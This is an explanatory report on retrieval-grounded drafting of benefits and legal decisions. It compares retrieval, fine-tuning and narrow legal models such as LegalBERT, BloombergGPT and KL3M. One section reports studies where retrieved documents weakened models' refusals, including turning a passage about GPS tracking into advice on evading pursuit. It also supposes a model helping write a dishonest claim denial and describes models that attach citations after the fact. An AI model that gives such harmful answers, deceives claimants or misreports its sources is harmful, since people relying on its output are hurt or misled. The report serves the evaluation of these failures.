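Retrieval grounding keeps an office's old letters out of the model's weights, so the model cannot learn their mistakes in training. Instead, the model reads the rules again for each claim. This works only if the system finds the right rule and the model applies it correctly, and tests of legal research tools show that both steps can fail.

### From a regulation to a letter

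Suppose section 4 of the heating allowance regulation sets the monthly income limit at $2,250, and section 5 lets households subtract child support payments from their income. A claimant who earns $2,400 and pays $200 in child support has a countable income of $2,200, so she qualifies.

The system first splits the regulation into passages, often a paragraph each, so that it can retrieve only the relevant ones. This can separate a rule from its exceptions. If the income limit in section 4 and its exception in section 5 end up in different passages, a search for the limit may return only section 4, and a claimant who qualifies under the exception may get a rejection letter.

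Next comes the search. A keyword search such as BM25, a standard formula, scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. An embedding search turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, q and p, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Keyword and embedding searches can both miss the right passage. A keyword search won't match "maintenance" in the case file with "child support" in section 5. An embedding search probably will, but it may also return the income limit for the rent allowance, which has nearly the same wording. In the Korean fire-safety test, two standard search models found only about half of the relevant documents in their first ten results.

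Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each passage the score

1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are its positions in the two lists. The June and July versions of section 4 differ only in a date and one figure. If the June version comes first in one list and second in the other, and the July version comes just behind it in both, the June version scores 0.0325 and the July version 0.0320. The outdated limit goes to the top because neither search takes the date of the claim into account. The office can prevent this by recording when each version applied and excluding the others before the search.

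The model then writes the letter from the case file and the top passages. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) warns that if the search has failed, the model "will faithfully quote the wrong passage". Even with the right passages, it may still compare the limit with income before child support, or use a limit learned in training instead of the one in the passages.

The last step is checking the citations. A program can look up whether section 4 exists, though even this takes some work. *Grounded in Law* (Figueiredo, Lucas and colleagues) describes a system in use at a Brazilian legal technology company, where citations vary in form and often point to a single item within a paragraph of an article. Checking whether the source supports the claim is much harder. Citing a real source that does not support the claim is called misgrounding. A letter that cites section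 4 for the statement "child support does not reduce your income" is misgrounded, because section 4 sets the limit and does not deal with child support.

Small failure rates add up across these steps. If each of the five works 98% of the time and failures are independent, the whole system works about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

### Fine-tuning and retrieval side by side

Early comparisons favored retrieval. In 2023, Ovadia and colleagues found that retrieval supplied models with facts better than continued pretraining did. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) also describes a test in which models learned little from question-and-answer pairs about recent news. It cites Balaguer and colleagues as showing that fine-tuning and retrieval can reinforce each other.

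*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports the opposite result in medicine. It compares a general 4-billion-parameter model with a version fine-tuned on medicine, each with and without retrieved passages from a textbook-style collection, on the full MedQA test set of US medical licensing questions. Fine-tuning significantly outperformed retrieval, and retrieval did not significantly help either model.

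Medical exams may suit fine-tuning unusually well. Much of the knowledge they test changes slowly and appears in many books, whereas the heating allowance limit appears in a few documents and changes in July. A question about a patient's symptoms may also share little wording with the passage that answers it, which makes the passage hard to find. In the test on Bangladeshi law, the researchers supplied the governing section themselves, and it helped five of six untuned models more than fine-tuning did. Search quality could therefore explain part of the disagreement.

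Some of the gain from fine-tuning may also come from practice with the answer format, as on the Bangladeshi bar examination. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) raises the same concern about supervised fine-tuning in general.

### Commercial research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two main suppliers of legal research in the United States, released retrieval-based AI tools in late 2023 and early 2024. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, a project separate from the Colorado trial. They filed their questions with an outside body before running the test (preregistration), so they could not choose questions according to how the tools performed.

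The 202 questions fell into four groups: 80 on general legal research, 70 on law that varies by place or has changed over time, 30 on simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 with a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand in two steps:

- Correctness: an answer is incorrect if it contains any false information. If the tool declines or gives an irrelevant reply, the answer counts as a refusal.
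- Groundedness: a correct answer is grounded if its key statements cite sources that support them, ungrounded if they have no citations, and misgrounded if the cited sources do not support them or do not apply.

A hallucination is any answer that is incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete. This definition is stricter than the usual one in computer science, where an answer is grounded if it follows the documents the model received. A letter that accurately quotes an outdated June regulation for a July claim would be grounded under the usual definition but a hallucination under this one.

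The results were as follows:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Thomson Reuters makes the second and third products. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, which explains many of its incomplete answers. When it gave a complete answer, it hallucinated about half the time. A fourth evaluator rescored 48 answers using only the written criteria and agreed with the original grade on 85%.

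All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of retrieval somewhat, because GPT-4 had instructions not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourage it from declining to answer.

Many of the errors were difficult to spot. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real case, but the state's supreme court had struck the law down in that case. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real opinion by another judge. Westlaw's tool several times reported the opposite of what a court had decided.

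The tools display the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could work out the likely causes of the hallucinations. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinations to which each cause contributed. Some hallucinations had more than one cause.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
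| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool often found useful documents but misread them, so better search alone would have prevented far fewer of its errors.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In a statement in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not meant to serve. The researchers replied that the company had refused several requests for access to the Westlaw product. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark concerned the product the researchers had not tested. Thomson Reuters then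 granted access, and the Westlaw product hallucinated on a third of the questions, so neither objection applies to the final version.

Thomson Reuters also argued that the study included types of questions its customers rarely or never ask. In the company's own tests on hundreds of real questions, with two lawyers grading each answer, accuracy was about 90%, which still leaves about one answer in ten wrong. Both this figure and the study's could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. But hallucinations were also common on the general research questions, and the company's reply contains no test data that an outsider could check.

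LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company makes a narrower public promise: "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". A link to a real document rules out an invented case but not misgrounding, as the Missouri example shows. LexisNexis released a new version of its system in late April 2024, just after the researchers had finished testing the old one.

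### Later tests

Those rates describe products from the spring of 2024. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports newer results, but for eight research systems rather than commercial products. The researchers paired two search methods with four models and asked 317 questions, in English about the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) and in French about Luxembourg's civil code. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one claim that the evidence did not support.

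| Model | GDPR: keyword search | GDPR: embedding search | Civil code: keyword search | Civil code: embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 32.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 21.5 | 41.1 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 36.2 | 8.3 | 22.0 |

GPT-5 did much better with keyword search, while GPT-4 did better with embedding search, so neither method was better overall. An office that upgrades its model should therefore test the whole system again, even if the search component stays the same.

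The lowest figures may be too low. A stricter measure counts only claims that the evidence contradicts, so its rate should never exceed the ordinary one. But for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6%, twice the ordinary rate of 8.3%. The two measures may compare the answers with different texts.

Rates also depend heavily on whether researchers count claims or whole answers. With keyword search on the GDPR questions, only 1.5% of GPT-5's claims were unsupported, but its answers contained 18 claims on average, and 20.1% of the answers had at least one unsupported claim. An office should count the letters that contain an error, because a claimant whose letter is wrong on one point gains nothing from the other 17 being right.

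Das and colleagues then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert. On the GDPR half of the questions, every system hallucinated most when the question had a false premise, at rates from 11.5% to 53.9%. The commercial tools in the 2024 study had been most accurate on such questions, so this weakness seems to depend on the system. A benefits claimant could easily ask a question with a false premise, such as why the $2,100 limit still applies in July.

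Giving the model more text isn't a safe substitute for a good search. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports how often 35 models invented answers when asked about things that didn't exist and so weren't in the documents. With 32,000 tokens of documents, only seven models did so less than 10% of the time, even at their best settings. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate, 1.2%, while Llama 3.1 70B invented answers 49.5% of the time. With 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%. For an office that handles benefits claims, these results favor giving the model a few well-chosen passages with each claim rather than the whole manual.

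### A claim of near-zero errors

Dantart (2026), in *Reliability by design*, reports that advanced retrieval nearly eliminates false citations. The test used 75 drafting tasks based on Spanish court cases, such as writing a ground of appeal. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, did each task in three ways, which produced 2,700 documents:

- Alone, with no sources.
- With basic retrieval.
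- With advanced retrieval, which adds a search model fine-tuned on Spanish law and a second model that picks the best 5 of 20 passages. The system also tells the model to extract claims from the sources before writing and to support every sentence with one of them.

Two of three senior lawyers graded each document without knowing which model or method had produced it. They counted a citation as false if the source did not exist, the details were wrong or the source did not support the argument (misgrounding). The abstract gives a false citation rate above 30% for models alone and error rates below 0.2% for advanced retrieval.

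The types of error are informative. In the main results, 26.8% of citations were false for models alone and 8.3% with basic retrieval. Multiplying these rates by the share of each error type gives the approximate percentage of all citations affected:

| Error | Model alone | Basic retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Source does not exist | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| Wrong court, number or date | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Misgrounding | 6.5% | 6.2% |
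| Repealed rule | 1.7% | 1.2% |

On these figures, basic retrieval nearly eliminated invented sources but barely reduced misgrounding. Magesh and colleagues' examples show the same weakness. This matters for an office because an officer who looks up a cited section will find out if it was invented, but must read it and compare it with the claim to detect misgrounding.

The figures for advanced retrieval are much less credible. Dantart gives its average false citation rate as 0.046%, but the rates for the twelve models run from 0.11% to 0.19%, and an average cannot be lower than every number in it. GPT-5.2's worst result on any task is 1.1%, and a document with one false citation would need about 90 citations to score that low. The rate for models alone is also inconsistent: over 30% in the abstract, 26.8% in the results and 31.9% in the discussion. Captions to the model-by-model results refer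 to "simulated empirical variability" without explaining it. Dantart also writes in the limitations section that the study did not explore sophisticated reranking or self-critique, although the advanced system supposedly relied on similar techniques.

An office could reasonably try reranking passages and checking each sentence against its source, but this study is not enough reason to expect an error rate below 0.2%.

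### Fine-tuning parts of a retrieval system

An office can combine the two approaches by fine-tuning the search component, as Dantart did. The training data are triplets of a query q, a passage p⁺ that answers it and a similar passage p⁻ that does not. A common method is to make this quantity smaller:

max(0, m − sim(q, p⁺) + sim(q, p⁻))

Here sim is the similarity between a query and a passage. The quantity reaches zero once the right passage scores higher than the wrong one by the margin m. The office could use a heating claim as the query, with the heating limit as the right passage and the rent limit as the wrong one. Dantart used more than 2.5 million triplets, far more than staff could write by hand. This training does not change the weights of the model that writes the letters, so it cannot damage that model's refusals or stored facts.

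The office can also train the writing model to make better use of the passages it receives. Each training example contains a question, retrieved passages and the right answer. *FedRAG* (2025) describes a small experiment in which this training raised the share of exactly correct answers from 17% to 27% in one run and from 27% to 34% in another. The untuned system's scores differed by 10 points between the runs, more than the average gain of 8.5 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. *Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems* (2025) argues for similar training in dialogue systems for specialized fields.

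Training the search model and the writing model together seems to bring no extra accuracy. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained the two models separately, jointly and in two phases. All three approaches improved answers by about the same amount, but they required considerably different amounts of computation. The best choice depended partly on whether the training data identified the right passage for each question. A benefits office often has this information because its old letters cite the regulations they rely on.

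Training the writing model brings back the risks of fine-tuning, including that the model becomes less likely to decline to answer when it lacks the information it needs. As with missing pay slips, the office should include some training examples that leave out the governing rule and in which the target response is to ask for it.

### Effects on refusals

Retrieval can change how a model responds to harmful requests even though it leaves the weights alone. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. Other models checked whether the paragraphs themselves contained harmful answers, and 94.7% of the sets did not. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for six of the models:

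| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Some models gave harmful answers based on harmless information. One turned a passage about how police track vehicles by GPS into advice on escaping pursuit. Others added harmful details from memory, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that refusals learned in safety training carry over poorly because a request to summarize sources differs so much from the requests in that training.

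Later results are more mixed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions: no documents, documents that contained the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. All five gave the most harmful answers when the documents contained the answer. Documents on the same topic clearly increased harmful answers only in Qwen 2.5 7B. Every model was safer with unrelated documents than with none, so a longer input alone does not seem to cause the problem.

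Part of that improvement is misleading. With unrelated documents, models often declined because the answer was not in the text. Asked how a certain book describes causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 first refused on safety grounds. When given documents about gardening, it replied that they did not mention the book. The second reply is an abstention, and Phi-4 could give a harmful answer if a search found the right passage.

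In the benefits office, retrieval could make a dishonest denial easier to write. If a manager asks for a false reason to deny a claim, the search may return a list of lawful grounds for the model to choose from. None of these studies tested for this. The office should run its refusal tests on the complete system, including the regulations it searches, because a test of the model alone could miss this failure.

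### When rules change or a claimant appeals

Retrieval has its clearest advantage when rules change, because the office can update its collection without retraining the model. On July 1, the office adds the new version of section 4, with its starting date, and the next letter can use it. The office keeps the June version for appeals about June claims.

The office still has to maintain the collection. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) lists synchronizing updates as one of the tasks that make these systems complex to run. If the regulations give the new limit but the staff manual still gives the old one, the search may return both. Even correct documents do not guarantee a current answer. After the US Supreme Court abandoned a legal standard for abortion restrictions, Ask Practical Law AI stated that the standard still applied. All three articles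 it cited discussed the change, and one mentioned it in the title.

Retrieval also makes a decision easier to trace. For every letter, the office can store the case file, the retrieved passages, their version dates and the draft. If the claimant appeals, an officer can see whether the system supplied the June or the July limit. A fine-tuned model without documents can also produce a citation, but it generates it from its weights, so no record connects the decision to a particular text.

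The stored passages show what the model received, which may differ from what it relied on. *LabourCrew* (2026) cites work by Wallat and colleagues in which models often settled on a statement first and attached a citation afterward. An office can test for this by changing the income limit in the supplied passage from $2,250 to $2,150 and rerunning the same claim. If the claimant earns $2,180 and the model still approves her, it is probably using a remembered limit or misreading the rule.

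Statements without citations also need attention. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases, possibly because the software suppressed citations to cases marked as bad law. This made the statements most likely to be wrong the hardest to check. The office could require a source for every statement of law in a letter and send any draft with an unsourced statement back to an officer.

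## Comparisons with narrow models trained from scratch

A general model given the right rules still writes each letter with weights shaped by trillions of tokens that nobody in the benefits office has read. The office could avoid this by training a narrow model from scratch on text from its own field. How well that works depends largely on whether the model classifies text or generates it. A classifier chooses among labels its builders fixed in advance, such as "new application" or "appeal", while a text generator writes freely, one token at a time, as general language models do.

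### Why a classifier cannot invent a citation

A classifier computes a probability for each label a document could have and returns the most probable one. If the labels are the sections of the heating allowance regulation, it can only return a section that exists. A text generator picks from tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and many of the sequences it could write name sections that don't exist.

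The classifier can still return the wrong section, such as section 4, on the income limit, when the case depends on section 5, on child support. This error resembles misgrounding, because the source is real but does not apply. The classifier's probabilities also add up to 1 even when no label fits, so a restaurant menu that arrives in the office's mail might be labeled an appeal with 90% confidence. An "other" label helps if the training examples include enough odd documents. Classifiers can be as badly calibrated as generators, and temperature scaling works on them in the same way.

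### LegalBERT

Many legal classifiers start from BERT, a general model that Google trained to fill in missing words and released in 2018. BERT represents a passage as a list of numbers. To build a classifier, developers add a layer that converts those numbers into label scores, then fine-tune the model on labeled examples.

*LEGAL-BERT* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2020) compared three starting points for this fine-tuning: ordinary BERT, BERT after continued pretraining on legal text, and new models trained only on legal text. The name LegalBERT covers the last two. Only LegalBERT-SC, with 110 million weights, and LegalBERT-SMALL, with 35 million, began from random weights. The versions marked FP, for "further pre-trained", inherit BERT's general knowledge.

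The training text came to 12 gigabytes of laws, judgments and contracts from Europe and the United States. The from-scratch models went through it about 40 times, on hardware that Google lent the team for free. The gains of LegalBERT over a carefully tuned ordinary BERT were small:

| Task | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Assigning subjects to EU laws | 0.2 |
| Predicting whether a court found a human rights violation | 0.8 |
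| Predicting which rights | 2.5 |
| Finding details in contract headers | 1.8 |
| Finding details in dispute clauses | 1.6 |
| Finding details in leases | 1.1 |

Training from scratch and continued pretraining gave mostly similar results, so legal text alone was enough to build a good classifier but had no clear advantage. LegalBERT-SMALL also came close to the larger version on most tasks. Trying more settings when fine-tuning ordinary BERT made a substantial difference on most tasks, and it takes much less compute than pretraining.

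### A small classifier against a large model

In 2026, *LAMUS* still used LegalBERT as a baseline, comparing it with Llama 3 8B, a general model about 70 times its size. The task was to label each sentence of a court opinion as fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other. Both models were trained on sentences from Texas criminal cases. On 647 test sentences, LegalBERT labeled 81.3% correctly and Llama, fine-tuned with an adapter, labeled 85.3% correctly. Labeling every sentence as fact would have been correct 62.0% of the time.

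Llama's lead of 26 sentences may not be real. Its 85.3% came from the best of 36 combinations of training settings, apparently chosen by its score on the test sentences. With its original settings, Llama scored 80.4%, slightly below LegalBERT. The labels are also imperfect, and the team estimates that 19.4% were wrong before a round of corrections.

This is better evidence for small classifiers than for training from scratch. *LAMUS* describes its LegalBERT as "further pretrained" on legal text, so it was probably one of the versions that started from BERT.

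The averages hide a serious weakness. LegalBERT recognized 94% of the facts, which made up most of the test, but only 11 of the 34 sentences that stated a rule or holding. Llama did much better on that label, with an F1 score of 0.71 against LegalBERT's 0.46, while LegalBERT was slightly ahead on facts, issues, analysis and conclusions. (F1 combines the share of a label's sentences that the model finds with the share of its uses of the label that are right.)

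### Sorting the benefits office's mail

Suppose the office receives 1,000 letters a week, of which 50 are appeals. A classifier that finds appeals as poorly as LegalBERT found rules would miss 34 of them. If it made 26 other mistakes, its accuracy would still be 94%. Those 34 claimants could lose their right to appeal if their letters sat in the wrong pile past the deadline.

The office can guard against this by measuring the share of letters found for each label and by treating appeals differently from the rest. If missing an appeal does 20 times as much harm as the cost of having an officer read one letter, an officer should read every letter for which

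20 × p(appeal) > 1,

which means every letter with more than a 5% chance of being an appeal. The rule works only if the classifier is well calibrated, so the office has to check this on its own mail.

With these precautions, a small classifier is well suited to sorting mail. The list of labels is short, and an officer can correct a misplaced letter. The categories stay the same when the income limit changes, and appeals look much the same from one month to the next.

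An Austrian government study suggests that writing is much more demanding than classification. Krenn, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *Wissenschaftliche Vorbereitung eines LLMs für die öffentliche Verwaltung* (scientific groundwork for a language model for public administration), collected approximate figures for small models trained to imitate large ones. Models with 60 to 100 million weights kept 95–99% of the large model's performance on classification. On complex writing, models with 1 to 3 billion weights kept 75–95%. A writing model trained without a larger one to imitate might do worse.

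### BloombergGPT

The best-known attempt to build a large language model for one field came from Bloomberg, the financial data company. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 569 billion tokens from a collection of 709 billion. Only 51% of the collection was financial. The rest was general text, because Bloomberg wanted one model that could handle both its ordinary language tasks and its specialized ones.

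The financial half of the collection shows how hard it is to find enough text. Bloomberg had been collecting financial documents for decades, yet 298 billion of the 363 billion financial tokens came from web pages. Bloomberg's own news and analysis supplied 5 billion, or 0.7% of both halves combined.

Wu and colleagues report that the model beat existing models on financial tasks by wide margins and matched or beat them on general ones. Some of the financial tests were Bloomberg's own, and the models it was compared with were those available by early 2023, so the result provides little evidence about the general models of 2026. Fine-tuned legal models that once led their field later fell behind newer general models, and a model trained from scratch could fall behind in the same way.

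*FinGPT* (2023), which argues for more open financial models, estimates that training BloombergGPT took 650,000 processor hours and cost $2.67 million. It adds that neither the model nor its data was public, and that financial knowledge goes out of date quickly while retraining is expensive. BloombergGPT's financial documents ended in July 2022, eight months before its own paper appeared. By 2025, it cost a similar amount to train Olmo 3, a general model with 32 billion weights, on roughly ten times as much text.

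### KL3M

KL3M is a closer precedent for a law firm or benefits office. 273 Ventures built it for legal work, and LawNext's *All about KL3M, the first LLM built from scratch for legal* (2024) describes it as the first language model made entirely for that market. In Legal IT Insider's *273 Ventures launches first large-scale legal dataset for building compliant AI models*, Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor and one of the founders, had earlier said of the project's data that it "can't write you a sonnet like GPT-4" but "has had a law diet".

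KL3M was trained on about 350 billion tokens of public-domain material, such as US government documents and old legal filings, according to VentureBeat's *The first Fairly Trained AI large language model is here* (2024). The first two versions had 170 million and 1.7 billion weights, and the smaller one could run on a MacBook Air. In March 2024 KL3M became the first language model to receive a certificate from Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that checks whether developers had the right to use their training data.

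The computing for the 1.7-billion-weight model was cheap. The model was trained on eight A100 processors in January and February 2024, according to ALEA Institute's *kl3m-003-1.7b Model* (2024). Even two full months of training would take about 11,500 processor hours and cost about $23,000 at $2 an hour, the rate implied by the Olmo 3 estimate. Much of the company's early work went into collecting and checking the documents.

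The evidence of quality is thin. The main measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In the company's own tests, the 1.7-billion-weight version of KL3M had a perplexity of 2.00 on legal text and 18.25 on Wikipedia, lower than ten other models on both. However, ALEA Institute's *kl3m-003-3.7b Model* lists identical scores for a later model twice the size, so one set was probably copied from the other.

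Low perplexity is also a poor guide to whether a letter is right. Legal text is full of stock phrases. When given the words "Governing Law", KL3M continued with standard contract wording about the agreement being governed by "the laws of". The sample ends there, just before the name of the state, which is what the parties would care about. Similarly, a benefits letter of 400 tokens might give the income limit in four of them. If a model's probability for each of those four fell from 90% to 10%, its perplexity on the letter would rise only from 2.00 to about 2.04.

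Katz told VentureBeat that several law firms were using KL3M but did not name them. 273 Ventures later donated the models to the ALEA Institute, which recommends them mainly as a starting point for fine-tuning because they are small and were not trained to follow instructions. The 3.7-billion-weight version's page showed 38 downloads in a month. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) released an expanded version of the data, with more than 132 million documents, along with the software for gathering them.

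### Government projects

Recent public projects that trained models from scratch have mostly built general ones. Krenn and colleagues describe two, the Swiss Apertus and the Dutch GPT-NL. GPT-NL has 26 billion weights and a budget of €13.5 million, including €4 million for pretraining. Apertus cost 27 million Swiss francs, including 7 million for pretraining, and took about two years to produce its first model. In both cases, at least 70% of the money went to things other than pretraining.

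Their estimates for a model with 13 billion weights show what an agency would save by starting from an existing one:

| Approach | Cost | Time until use |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | €14–30 million or more | 18–24 months or more |
| Continued pretraining | €2–5 million | 6–12 months |
| Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter | €100,000–400,000 | 2–4 months |

A retrieval pilot running on an agency's own computers would take about 6 to 18 weeks, so the study's roadmap for Austria puts training a new base model in the last of its four phases.

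Germany's justice ministries have also chosen to build on existing models. Their project, still active in 2026, began in early 2023 to train a language model on court records that had never been public. *Generative Language Model for the Judiciary (GSJ)*, from the Technical University of Munich, explains that court files are too sensitive to send to outside suppliers, so the model has to run on the justice administrations' own computers. The team met that requirement with open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. A contract published by Landtag NRW, the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, calls for a working prototype and trials in the first three quarters of 2026.

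### What a known training set is worth

Control over the data is the best argument for training from scratch. The office could search all of its model's training data for "$2,100" and remove documents with the old limit. It would also know it had the right to use each document. Bommarito and colleagues regard this as a pressing legal matter and cite *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a copyright case over training data. A court had ruled against the AI company in that case by April 2025.

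They apply a strict standard and left out Wikipedia, whose license requires anyone reusing its text to credit the source and share the result on the same terms. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, whether a general notice to customers would be enough. The foundation said no, and a language model can't easily credit the particular articles behind each answer.

But neither advantage requires a narrow model. Olmo 3 and Apertus are general models with published training data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of 7.6 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, compared with 3 terabytes for the KL3M collection. In a controlled comparison, the more varied Common Pile produced substantially better language models than KL3M. An office mainly concerned with licensing would probably do better with a general model trained on such data.

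A narrow model may also lack unwanted abilities. In 273 Ventures' tests, KL3M produced less toxic text than other small models, including Microsoft's Phi-2. A model trained only on regulations and case files probably couldn't write working malware. However, it could write a dishonest denial using the same language it needs for an honest one.

Narrow models trained from scratch are easier to inspect mainly when they are classifiers. If a classifier has ten labels, the office can tabulate how often it confuses each label with each of the other nine. A text generator has too many possible outputs for that, even if it is small and its training text is known.

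### Too little text to learn from

An office's own records would not be nearly enough to train a generator. A common guide, cited by Krenn and colleagues, is about 20 training tokens per weight, or 140 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion weights. Recent developers have used far more. The smaller Apertus model has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

If the benefits office has ten years of letters, at 50,000 a year and 300 words each, it has 150 million words, or roughly 200 million tokens. That is enough by this guide to train a model with 10 million weights. Adding a labor code of 400,000 words would increase the total by less than half a percent.

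Two hobby projects trained larger models of this kind, with poor results. Kotichitturu, in *SLM-125M — Base*, trained a model with 125 million weights on 2 billion tokens of US case law, company filings and educational web pages, which took 52 minutes and cost $31.25. When asked "What is the minimum net worth?", the model repeated the question followed by a row of question marks. Another model of the same size, described on Hugging Face's *slm-125m-base* page, was trained on text that was about 76% legal. It scored 19.5% on CaseHOLD, a five-option multiple-choice test about court holdings, where guessing would score 20%. Neither model was trained to answer questions, so fine-tuning would help, but it would have little reasoning ability to build on.

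These models also have not been trained to refuse requests. A third project's Hugging Face page warns against using its legal model as a chatbot without instruction and safety tuning. An office would have to train such a model to abstain from answering as well.

The rules a narrow generator learns in training would go out of date, just as they do in a fine-tuned one. Retrieving current regulations would help, but only if the model could read and correctly apply a regulation that was not in its training data, which is what small models do worst.

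### Writing a reasoned decision

Writing the letter for the claimant who earns $2,400 a month and pays $200 in child support means subtracting the payment, comparing the remaining $2,200 with the limit for the right month, citing both sections and explaining the result. A classifier that returns only "approve" or "deny" can't give those reasons, and a denial without specific reasons would not meet the standard for Medicaid letters.

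For routine claims, the office could use a classifier to identify the kind of claim, an ordinary program to do the subtraction and look up the limit by date, and a template with wording that a lawyer had approved for each outcome. A letter produced this way can't cite an invented section, but it can still be wrong if the classifier picks the wrong kind of claim or someone enters the child support payment incorrectly.

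This arrangement fails when the dispute is about something the templates don't cover. The claimant may pay her former partner's rent and say this counts as child support. Someone then has to read the agreement, decide whether section 5 applies and answer her argument. A strong general model, given the regulation and the file, could at least draft that answer for an officer. KL3M's perplexity and toxicity figures are no reason to expect the same of a narrow generator, and an office that trained one would have to prove from scratch that the model could reason well enough.

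## Records of systems in use

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, has worked with both fine-tuned and general models. In 2024 it had a model trained on US case law, in 2025 it added general models from several suppliers, and in August 2026 it announced its own legal model. Its published results suggest that a specialist model's lead over general models can disappear within a year or two, but they include almost no information about mistakes in clients' work.

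### A model trained on case law

Harvey's founders started with an untuned general model. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, they had GPT-3 answer 100 landlord and tenant questions from an online forum. Attorneys said they would have sent 86 of the answers to a client without editing.

For case-law research, Harvey tried fine-tuning through OpenAI's public service and retrieval, but found both inadequate. It then worked with OpenAI to add the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal data, first from Delaware and then from across the United States, to a custom version of GPT-4. In a comparison with GPT-4, attorneys at ten of the largest law firms preferred the custom model's answers 97% of the time.

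That preference is weak evidence of accuracy. Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg said the attorneys usually chose the custom model's answer because it was longer and more complete. A longer answer also has more room for errors. Users' opinions can also differ from measured benefits, as they did for Colorado's drafting tool.

OpenAI also reports an 83% increase in "factual responses", but gives no starting figure. If the increase refers to the share of answers that were factual, it could mean a rise from 10% to 18% or from 50% to 92%. Weinberg said that the model did not make up cases and that the cited cases supported every sentence. OpenAI does not say how many citations were checked.

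### General models catch up

In May 2025, Harvey (2025) reported that seven models outperformed the system it had originally benchmarked on BigLaw Bench, its own collection of legal tasks. This was less than a year after the first results, and three of the seven models came from suppliers other than OpenAI. Harvey ran the models inside its software and adjusted them for it, so an office using them without that software might get worse results. Harvey also does not say whether the older system included the case-law model.

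Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general models' scores rose from about 60% in the GPT-4o generation to 90% in the GPT-5 generation. A firm that trained a specialist model in 2024 to make up for general models' weak legal reasoning would have found much of that weakness gone by early 2026.

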